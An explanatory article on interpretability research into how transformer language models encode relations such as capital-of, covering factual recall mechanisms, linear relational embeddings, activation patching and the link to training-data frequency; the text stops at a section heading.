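# How language models represent relations and functions between concepts

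## What does it mean for a language model to represent a relation?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model such as GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, ranks "trumpet" first. The prompt contains a person and the kind of fact needed about him, but not the instrument. The model has to supply the instrument from its training, rather than another fact about him such as his birthplace.

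A relation is a rule that links one kind of thing to another. Plays-the-instrument links musicians to instruments, capital-of links countries to cities, and antonym-of links words to words. A relation that gives exactly one output for each input is a function. Capital-of is nearly a function, but aunt-of is not, because a person can have two aunts. A single fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), an example from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023).

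### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; suppose here that each of the four words is one token. It looks up a vector for each token in a table, and this list of numbers is the token's first hidden state. A stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J) then updates the hidden states. Each layer makes two additions:

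new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. At "the", each head computes a weight for every position up to and including "the", then adds up transformed copies of the hidden states at those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state at "the" into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-J).

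Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Davis" is the same whether the next words are "plays the" or "was born in". If the model retrieves anything about trumpets at "Davis", attention has to carry it to "the", because the model computes the next-token scores from the hidden state at "the" alone.

Since every layer adds to the same running vector, a researcher can also apply the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer and see which tokens score highest, a method called the logit lens. At the final position, it shows roughly which layer first makes the answer the top-scoring token. At a subject token, it tends to show words associated with the subject. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied it to "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 and found "Marvel", "Ultron",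 "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens. The results are only approximate, and they are least accurate in the early layers, whose hidden states differ most from the form that the unembedding is trained to decode.

### In the weights, in the prompt, or only in behaviour

Saying that a model represents a relation can mean different things. In the Miles Davis case, the fact is stored in the weights, the numbers set by training. But a prompt can also state a fact that was not in the training data. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up records such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", then asked for one of the two markers. Geography learned in training doesn't help with this task, so the model has to keep track of which marker goes with which country. A prompt can also convey a relation without naming it. "LeBron James basketball,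 Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi" has no verb, but the examples show that the next word should be "soccer". Researchers have isolated vectors, called function vectors, that carry this kind of task from the examples to the answer.

Sometimes a relation is visible only in the model's behaviour. The model answers correctly for many subjects, but nobody has found a single internal object that corresponds to the rule. For example, GPT-J names the chief executives of dozens of companies, but Hernandez and colleagues found no single linear map that reproduced more than a few of those answers. Such an object may still exist in a form that a search for linear maps would miss.

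### Relations in networks before transformers

Researchers were studying how a network could hold triples long before the transformer. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Together the trees had 24 people and used 12 relations. The input switched on one unit for a person and one for a relation, such as Colin and has-aunt, and the network had to switch on the output units for the correct person or people. Information about the input person had to pass through a group of only six units.

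After training on 100 of the 104 possible triples, the network completed the other four correctly. One of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not explicitly encode any of these features. They arose because they let the network treat an English person and the Italian counterpart almost alike, so what it learned from one tree carried over to the other.

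Four held-out triples are too few for a strong test. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses the same architecture, and *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) reports that it had difficulty when more than four triples were left out of training. The later paper instead represents each concept as a vector and each relation explicitly as a matrix. Applying a relation means multiplying the concept's vector by the relation's matrix, so that R·a is close to b whenever (a, R, b) is true.

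Their toy example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping from 9 back to 0. If the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 0 at 0 degrees, then "+3" is the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. Applying it to 4, at 144 degrees, gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. The method found an equivalent arrangement by itself from 70 of the 90 possible triples and completed the other 20 correctly.

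Minimising the distance between R·a and b is not enough for training, because shrinking every vector and matrix to zero achieves it without capturing any relations. Paccanaro and Hinton instead gave each candidate concept v a score of exp(−‖R·a − v‖²) and maximised the right answer's share of the total, so R·a has to be close to b and far from every other concept. On the family trees, the method completed all 12 held-out triples with only three-dimensional vectors, and it gave the correct answers for Colin's two aunts even when both facts were left out of training. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) extended the approach to trees and lists.

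These networks trained on triples. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained word vectors only to predict words from their neighbours in ordinary text, and relations turned up anyway, as differences between vectors. To find the word that stands to "small" as "biggest" stands to "big", they computed

X = vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small")

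and took the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the direction of X. With invented numbers in two dimensions, let "big" be (4, 1), "biggest" (4, 3) and "small" (1, 1). The difference between the first two is (0, 2). Adding it to "small" gives (1, 3), and if training has gone well, "smallest" lies close by.

The search excludes the words in the question, which raises the method's measured accuracy. Without this exclusion, the word nearest to X could be "small" itself when the difference vector is short. Even with the exclusion, skip-gram vectors got 55% of semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 59% of grammatical ones exactly right in a comparison of architectures. These results were impressive for vectors trained without supervision on relations, but the method was far from a reliable way to look up answers.

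Adding a fixed vector also can't map two different vectors to the same result, whereas multiplying by a matrix can. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, and a matrix can map both men to the same result by discarding the directions in which their vectors differ. Hernandez and colleagues allowed for both operations, in the form W·s + b, when they looked for relations inside transformers.

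### Three stages of factual recall

In a transformer, the subject and the relation start out at different positions, so the model has to combine them. Geva and colleagues found where this happens in GPT-2 (the 48-layer version with 1.5 billion parameters) and in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, like "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

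In the early layers, the hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject's attributes. Researchers measured this by taking the top 50 tokens under the logit lens and counting how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's raw token vectors in GPT-2, before any layer had acted. Most of this enrichment comes from the MLP layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. The enrichment is useful because attention only looks backward. At "Davis", no information about the coming question is available yet, so the state has to hold many attributes to serve any question.

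Information about the relation moves to the last token. Geva and colleagues traced it by blocking the last token from attending to chosen positions over a window of neighbouring layers and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The first drop peaked at earlier layers than the second, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

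Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at some layer, passed through the unembedding, had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The heads do more than copy, because the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state but first in the attention output. Some of the facts seem to be stored in the heads, since for 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the parameters of a single head already mapped the subject's tokens to the attribute.

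The general account holds up better on newer models than its details do. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLP layers in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers also contributed heavily, by some measures more than the MLP layers.

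Enrichment also seems to take several steps rather than a single lookup. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. Counting the initial token vectors, the sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and they often skipped layers in between. For more than 80% of facts, a second, deeper set also worked. Information can also bypass the subject's token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) concerns facts that change with the date, where the prompt names a year and the model must choose among several stored objects. In four open models, the year affects the answer partly through the subject's last token and partly by a direct path to the final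 position, and most queries involve both paths.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Evidence from the logit lens shows that an attribute can be read out of a hidden state, but not that later layers use it. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states or other internal vectors, have the same limitation, since a probe can rely on a pattern that no later layer uses. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads just before the object of a sentence. The probes picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. But Popovič and Färber warn that tracing a probe's decision back to particular heads explains the probe and not the model's own computation.

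Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, writes it into the same place during a run on another prompt, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes in the predicted way, the state had control over the answer.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides the clearest example. Agarwal copied the final token's hidden state from a donor prompt to a receiving prompt, one layer at a time. In one test, the receiving prompt was a request for the capital of France, and the donor was a request for the language of France. If the output changes from "Paris" to "French", that state controls which relation the model applies. Using a request for the capital of Japan as the donor tests whether the state controls the subject instead, in which case the output should change to "Tokyo". Because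 the patch might simply carry over a finished answer, Agarwal also used a request for the language of Japan as the donor. A copied answer would give "Japanese", whereas a transferred relation would give "French", because the model would apply it to the receiving prompt's subject. At the best layer for each of four models, the output matched a transferred relation in 79 to 86% of cases and a copied answer in at most 11%.

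Relation patches began to work at much earlier layers than subject patches. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, relation patches began to succeed consistently (above 40%) at layer 10 and subject patches at layer 20. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, they did so at layers 16 and 32. The subject was nevertheless available from the start at the token that names the country. In the early layers, patching that token changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time, while patching the final token worked in about 2% of cases. These results come from short fill-in-the-blank prompts, and longer text may behave differently.

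Wei and colleagues found a related gap in Qwen-2.5-3B with questions about which continent a country is in. At the end of the question, the difference between asking about Kenya and asking about China was readable in early layers, but reversing it affected the answer only in later layers. The pattern was less regular in a companion test on three models, and in Llama, no sustained range of layers was found where such an edit worked.

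A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may reach the same answer another way. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues restored early attention outputs in a run with a corrupted subject and recovered much of the right answer's probability, which suggested that those outputs mattered. But cutting the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the restored effect, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. The model's output lost a large share of its subject-related words only when they zeroed attention over five consecutive layers. The backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found in deeper layers pose the opposite problem. Interventions can make the model recall a fact through them, but we don't know whether it ever does so in an ordinary run.

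## Can a single matrix stand in for a relation such as capital-of?

When a prompt asks for a country's capital, the later layers of a transformer turn the enriched hidden state at the country's name into the name of a city. This computation is nonlinear, but it could still be almost linear over the hidden states of countries. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by computing one affine map per relation directly from the model and comparing each map's predictions with the model's own. They call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton's method for small networks.

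### Deriving the map

Suppose only the subject of a prompt changes and the rest of the wording stays fixed. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some chosen layer. Let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which determines the answer. The model computes o from s by a function F, so o = F(s).

Take one subject, say France, with hidden state s₀. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of F at s₀. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes as one number in s changes. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so J is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The first-order Taylor expansion of F around France is

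F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀)

Collecting the terms that don't contain s turns this into an affine map:

F(s) ≈ W·s + b, where W = J and b = F(s₀) − J·s₀

The approximation is exact at France and good close by. It works for Japan only if F is nearly affine over the whole range of countries, so that J is about the same at each one. Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b at eight subjects and average the results, assuming that the nonlinear deviations cancel out. Each of the eight prompts starts with the other seven facts as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with a city than with another plausible word.

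The procedure computes the map W from the derivatives of the model's own computation rather than training it to give right answers. W is therefore less likely than a probe to capture a pattern the model doesn't use.

The averaged Jacobian does have one systematic fault, which is that it is too flat. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard size before using it (layer normalisation), so the map can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. Hernandez and colleagues measured the error by moving from one subject's state to another's in a straight line and adding up the true change in the output along the way. The true change was about 2.5 times what W predicted for plays-the-sport, and 4.2 times for capital-of. They therefore multiply W by a constant β:

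LRE(s) = β·W·s + b

They use one β per model rather than one per relation, and for GPT-J it is 2.25.

### A worked example with two countries

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write the map in a form that makes the role of β easier to see. If the Jacobian is the same at every reference subject, their form is

prediction = anchor + β·J·(s − mean s)

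The anchor is the model's average output over the reference subjects, and "mean s" is their average hidden state. Only the second term depends on the subject.

Suppose hidden states have just two numbers. The unembedding vector is (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Tokyo, so the first number of the prediction is the score for Paris and the second is the score for Tokyo. Let the anchor be (0.6, 0.4), which gives Paris the higher score. Let J be 0.15 times the identity matrix, and let the mean of s be (0.5, 0.5). Japan's hidden state is (0, 1), which differs from the mean by (−0.5, 0.5).

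With β = 1, the prediction is (0.6, 0.4) + 0.15·(−0.5, 0.5) = (0.525, 0.475), and the map wrongly gives Paris.

With β = 2.25, it is (0.6, 0.4) + 0.3375·(−0.5, 0.5) = (0.431, 0.569), and the map gives Tokyo.

The Jacobian pushes the prediction in the right direction in both cases, but at β = 1 it pushes too weakly to overcome the anchor. Rohweder and colleagues describe the same problem in real models, where an unscaled map returns much the same object for every subject.

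This form scales the bias as well as the matrix, because its constant part is anchor − β·J·(mean s). Hernandez and colleagues scale only W and leave b unchanged. For β above 1, the two versions differ by a constant vector, (β − 1)·J·(mean s). Adding this vector in the example would raise both scores by 0.094, so Tokyo would still score higher. In a real model, the vector can raise some tokens' scores more than others, so the two versions may rank the objects differently.

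### Faithfulness and causality

An LRE should first of all reproduce the model's answers for subjects not used to build it. Faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which the top token decoded from LRE(s) matches the full model's top token. It measures agreement with the model rather than with the facts, although Hernandez and colleagues test only on facts that the model gets right. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines faithfulness as the share of true objects that the map predicts.

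Agreement could still be a coincidence, so the second test intervenes on the model. If the map describes how the model gets from subject to object, then running it backwards should show how to change the subject's hidden state to get a different object. Suppose that subject s leads to o and another subject s′ leads to o′. Then

o = β·W·s + b and o′ = β·W·s′ + b

Subtracting the first from the second removes b, and solving for the difference between the subjects gives the edit:

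Δs = s′ − s = (1/β)·W⁻¹·(o′ − o)

In the two-country example with β = 2.25, France is at (1, 0) and Japan is at (0, 1), and their predictions differ by (0.3375, −0.3375). Dividing this difference by 0.15 and then by 2.25 gives (1, −1), and adding that to Japan's position gives exactly France's. Because larger edits worked better in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues drop the factor 1/β, which makes the edit 2.25 times as long.

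Inverting W can also amplify noise. W stretches some directions much more than others, by factors called singular values, and inverting it means dividing by these factors. Noise in a direction with a factor of 0.001 is therefore multiplied by 1,000. A low-rank pseudoinverse avoids this by inverting only the largest singular values and setting the rest to zero. For GPT-J, the number kept ranged from 17 to 243 out of 4,096, depending on the relation.

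The causality score is the share of edits that make the intended object the model's top next token. After one edit that used the guitarist Cat Stevens as the second subject, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

### Results for 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Most of the facts concern people, companies and places, and the rest cover word forms, common sense (the colour of a fruit) and social stereotypes (the gender associated with an occupation). GPT-J completed about half the facts correctly, and the tests used only those. The scores are averages over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

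Faithfulness averaged 59% and was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Rohweder and colleagues have since repeated the measurement for 28 of the relations on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025.

| Relation | Distinct objects | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% | not tested |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
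| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The two faithfulness columns are not strictly comparable. For OLMo, the layer and β were chosen for each relation to give the best results on the same subjects used for scoring, which raises the numbers. Even so, the relations at the top and bottom of the list have hardly changed.

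The map for capital-of does well in both models, but it was tested on few countries. The dataset has 24 countries. After eight are used to build the map, 16 remain for testing in GPT-J and fewer than ten in OLMo. Rohweder and colleagues also ran a harder test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo named all 22 capitals correctly, and the map reproduced 12 of them. A version that used the matrix from the largest-city relation also reproduced 12. The capital-of map got seven of the nine countries from the original dataset right but only five of the 13 new ones, which appear less often in text. For Kazakhstan it returned the country's own name, and for Morocco it returned Paris. A single matrix can therefore stand in well for capital-of on well-known countries, but its results on the rest are mediocre.

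Simpler methods did worse on GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues tried four:

- applying the unembedding to s directly, with no map at all;
- adding a fixed vector to s, as in word-vector analogies;
- fitting a linear regression to the same number of examples;
- computing an LRE from the subject's raw token embedding, before any layer has acted.

The LRE was the most faithful method in every category of relation. The weak result for raw embeddings matters most, because it means the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject, not just on which word it is. The comparison with a fixed vector suggests that the matrix contributes to the LRE's faithfulness. Setting β to 0 supports the same conclusion, because it leaves only the constant b, so every subject gets the same answer and faithfulness averages 17%.

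The regression was a weak comparison, since eight examples are very few for fitting a matrix of that size. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested regression more fairly by fitting it on up to three-quarters of each relation's facts. In four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families), faithfulness averaged 53 to 56% over 28 relations. Always giving the relation's most common answer would have scored about 20%, and Lu and colleagues warn that raw faithfulness scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

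The approach also works on new relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applied it to a standard set of word analogies. On GPT-J, the affine map was 95% faithful for relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, and 61% faithful for the others. The matrix alone, without the bias, reached 90% and 40%. The best β was 7, about three times the value that worked for the original relations, so β depends on the data as well as the model.

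### How strong is the causal evidence?

Causality averaged 81% in GPT-J, well above faithfulness, and the two scores correlated at 0.84 across relations. So where the map predicts the model's answers well, researchers can usually also use it to change them. The choice of settings somewhat inflates this correlation, though. Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree as closely as possible, and at β = 1 the correlation is only 0.58. They also chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality, and choosing them for the best faithfulness instead lowers the correlation to 0.74.

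An edit can work where a prediction fails, for two reasons. The bias cancels out of the edit, so an error in b doesn't affect it. The model's own nonlinear layers also still do the decoding after the edit, so the new state only has to be one that those layers process as the new subject. For chief executives, 31% of edits succeeded although the map reproduced only 6% of the model's answers.

Two comparisons make the causal result more convincing. Replacing s with the second subject's hidden state sets a natural upper limit on the edit's effect, and for the relations shown in detail, the LRE edit closely followed that limit across layers. Writing the answer into the subject's position, either as the output state o′ or as the object's unembedding vector, gave different results. The edit therefore seems to make the subject's hidden state resemble another subject's, rather than just insert the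 answer.

### Only the first token counts

The state o predicts a single token, so both scores check only the first token of the object. An LRE can't distinguish Bill Gates from Bill Clinton if the tokenizer makes "Bill" a token. In GPT-J's vocabulary, the 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens, because so many names start with "University of". The names of the 968 fathers have 400 different first tokens. Most relations have few objects that share a first token, and 26 of the 47 have none.

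Rohweder and colleagues found a more extreme case. Two relations, the birth years and the election years of US presidents, at first scored 100% on OLMo. Its tokenizer splits off the space before a year as a separate token, so the map only had to match the model's prediction of a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%. For the university relation, the model's output was just "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

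These errors mostly inflate the scores, so they can't explain why the map fails on fathers and chief executives. They do make some of the middling scores hard to trust.

### Does a low score mean that no matrix exists?

No method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% for chief executives at any layer, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. They infer that the model decodes this relation nonlinearly, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly at one layer.

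A low score could also come from the method used to estimate the map. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compares the Jacobian method with a trained linear probe on questions about whole sentences, such as what tense a sentence is in or whether it is true. The probe had to reproduce, from the sentence's hidden state alone, the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers when asked the question. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe closely matched the model's answers for both tense and truth. The Jacobian method came close only for truth, and its results depended heavily on β.

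The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which trained on thousands of sentences, while the Jacobian method used a small set of examples. But it shows that a linear relationship can exist where the Jacobian method misses it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) likewise finds linear structure where the earlier work reported none, after fitting maps to many more facts per relation. As with any probe, neither result shows that the model uses these linear maps. A low LRE score shows that this method failed, but it is weaker evidence that no suitable matrix exists.

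### Why the map stops working in late layers

How well the map works depends heavily on which layer s comes from. For plays-the-sport in GPT-J, it works well on hidden states from layers 7 to 17, but its faithfulness drops sharply in later layers.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at the subject both stores information about the subject for later tokens to use and helps predict the next token, which after "Lionel Messi" is "plays". They think that in the late layers the model overwrites information it doesn't need for that prediction. To test this, they removed the relation's wording from the prompt, so that the token right after the name was the object itself, the sport. Faithfulness then kept rising through the late layers instead of collapsing.

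Causality drops at earlier layers than faithfulness does, probably for a different reason. An edit at layer 15 changes the subject's hidden state only from that layer on, but attention in earlier layers may already have copied information about the original subject to later tokens. Replacing the whole hidden state with another subject's also stops working at about the same layer, so the limitation seems to come from single-layer edits in general, not from the LRE.

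### The attribute lens

A researcher who has an LRE for a relation can apply it to any hidden state in any prompt, then use the unembedding to turn the result into a ranking of tokens. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. Unlike the logit lens, it shows which object ranks highest for one chosen relation. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports ranks basketball highly and the one for universities does the same for Princeton. Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

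They then tried it on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model got right without the distraction.

| | True object ranked first | True object in top three |
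|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated: model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated: attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat: model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat: attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The lens reads the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here "England". In more than half of the cases, the true capital could still be read from that state even though the model went on to output "Oslo". This makes sense if the early layers add facts about England at that token regardless of the surrounding text. The lens is limited as a lie detector because it needs a separate map for every relation, fails where those maps fail, and returns an object for any vector, even the state of a subject the model has learned nothing about.

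A more recent method does not require choosing a relation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also averages Jacobians, but over a thousand varied prompts and all later positions in the text. The resulting Jacobian lens lists words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. In the last few layers, its output also switches to the predicted next token, and in its basic form it too covers only single-token concepts.

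### Running the map backwards to find concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead used the inverted LRE to find a direction in the model's hidden states for a concept such as "located in France". They took the states that the model produces for the object "France", subtracted the bias b, multiplied by the pseudoinverse of W, averaged the results, and scaled the average to length one. The usual approach is to train a probe on places inside and outside France. To classify a new city, they picked the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state.

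They changed the LRE in two ways. Their version predicts the average state over all the object's tokens, which eases the first-token problem, and it takes that state from a layer well before the last. In Llama2-7b, the directions identified the right object 81% of the time, against 73% for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. In GPT-J the figures were 81% and 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The directions also worked better for editing. Subtracting the old concept's direction and adding the new one's succeeded in 78% of cases in Llama2-7b, against 69% with the classifier's directions. This is an easier test than the causality score above, because the new object only has to become more probable than the old one.

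Low rank was essential here too. Performance in Llama2-7b peaked when the inverse kept about 200 of 4,096 dimensions, which suggests that only a small part of W carries the relation. When Chanin and colleagues built the map from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example had a different object but only 31% if it had the same object. They suspect that a different object keeps the direction from overfitting to one example, but they have not tested this.

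The method needs at least two subjects for every object, one to find the direction and another to test it. Only one country has Paris as its capital, so Chanin and colleagues had to leave capital-of out of their evaluation.

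## Why are some relations close to linear and others not?

On OLMo-3-7B, the same procedure produces an LRE that is 88% faithful for capital-of but only 7% faithful for a person's father. The gap could come from the training data, the subjects, the kind of relation, or the way researchers measure linearity. Evidence supports all four explanations, and they are hard to separate.

### How often the training data mentions the pair

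Ordinary text mentions France and Paris together far more often than it mentions most people together with their fathers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether such differences in frequency help explain why some relations are closer to linear than others. They used 24 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection and three models with public training data: GPT-J and two earlier OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

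A model trains on sequences of fixed length. For OLMo, Merullo and colleagues searched the training sequences, about 2 trillion tokens, and counted one co-occurrence for each sequence that contained both a subject and its object. For GPT-J, they had to count over whole documents instead. These counts are only a proxy for how often the text states a fact, since a text can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital.

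The main measure of each map was its causality score, because a model early in training gives nearly the same answer to every input, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Average causality rose above 90% once a relation's pairs had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

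Causality depended on how often the pairs had appeared in the training text, not on how much other text the model had been trained on. Merullo and colleagues repeated the measurement on eight saved copies of the OLMo models, taken after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Relations above the threshold had high causality even in the earliest copy.

Models are also more accurate on frequent facts, and the quality of the linear map, measured by causality, correlated with accuracy at 0.74. But a model can learn facts without forming a good linear map for them. With examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, while the causality score for that relation is only 44%. These facts are rare, with a star and its constellation co-occurring about 21 times on average. Only one other relation, from products to the companies that make them, shows such a large gap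 between accuracy and causality.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody changed the training data to test for a causal effect. Such a test would require training a second model with some pairs made rarer or more common, which is expensive. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim. The correlation also fell to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, where co-occurrence is a worse proxy because a text can explain what a historian is without using the phrase "researching history".

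Rohweder and colleagues later found a weaker correlation for factual relations too. On OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the object's frequency alone. They used a different score, a somewhat different set of relations and document-level counts, so this isn't a failed replication. But the correlation with co-occurrence is probably lower than 0.82 in general.

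Merullo and colleagues used this link to estimate what a model was trained on. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B that predicts how often an object appears in the training data from how well the linear maps work. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used the model's probabilities for the answers. Some errors were very large. For example, the regression estimated that the constellation Boötes appears 974,550 times, but it appears 2,817 times.

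### Whether the subject already points to the answer

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a linear map works when the answer is salient, meaning the subject's hidden state already inclines the model to produce it before the prompt names any relation. To measure salience, they adapted the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

That lens resembles an LRE without a relation. It has one Jacobian J per layer, averaged over many varied prompts, and it reads a hidden state h as

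token scores = unembedding applied to J·h

after the usual rescaling of J·h. Unlike an LRE, the lens has no constant b to push every output towards the same kind of answer, so its ranking of tokens depends entirely on h. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly uninterpretable.

The entity lens averages over a narrower set of prompts. For countries, it puts several reference countries into the prompt "{} is known for" and computes a Jacobian Jᵢ at each one's hidden state sᵢ. It can then read the state s of a new country in two ways:

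noncontrastive: mean of Jᵢ·s

contrastive: mean of Jᵢ·(s − sᵢ)

The contrastive version subtracts what the new country shares with the references. For Russia, it ranks words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" above "Europe". The subtraction can also remove the answer when the references share it. When Rohweder and colleagues read the states of French speakers using eight other French speakers as references, the median rank of "French" was 665, compared with 47 when the references spoke other languages. With the noncontrastive version, the rank barely changed.

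Each relation was scored by looking up the lens rank of the model's own answer for each subject. The median rank was about 7 out of the whole vocabulary for capital-of, about 5,000 for fathers, and about 30,000 for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens score had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Spearman correlation compares the order of the relations rather than the exact values. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people or countries, was left out.

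Rohweder and colleagues ran a check that doesn't involve the lens. They let the model write freely about each subject and recorded whether the right object appeared. A city's country appeared 96% of the time and a person's father 11%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the object in its top five.

The strength of the main result depends on the model and the details of the method. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen3 8B, the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the contrastive entity lens did (0.79 against 0.66). The original prompt gave a correlation of only 0.34 in Qwen3 8B. Adding a line break before the prompt raised it to 0.66, apparently because the model's hidden states are abnormally large at the first position. In OLMo, the correlation would have been 0.42 without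 the correction for the two relations whose answers are years.

It is also unclear how much salience explains. The lens and the LRE both average Jacobians over subjects of one type, and they differ mainly in the prompt. Their agreement shows that when an LRE can decode an answer, a similar linear readout computed without the relation in the prompt often can too. This suggests that much of the variation lies in the subject's hidden state, but it doesn't explain why some answers become salient. Frequent co-occurrence in training is an obvious candidate, so frequency and salience may be two steps of one explanation.

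### How many subjects share an object

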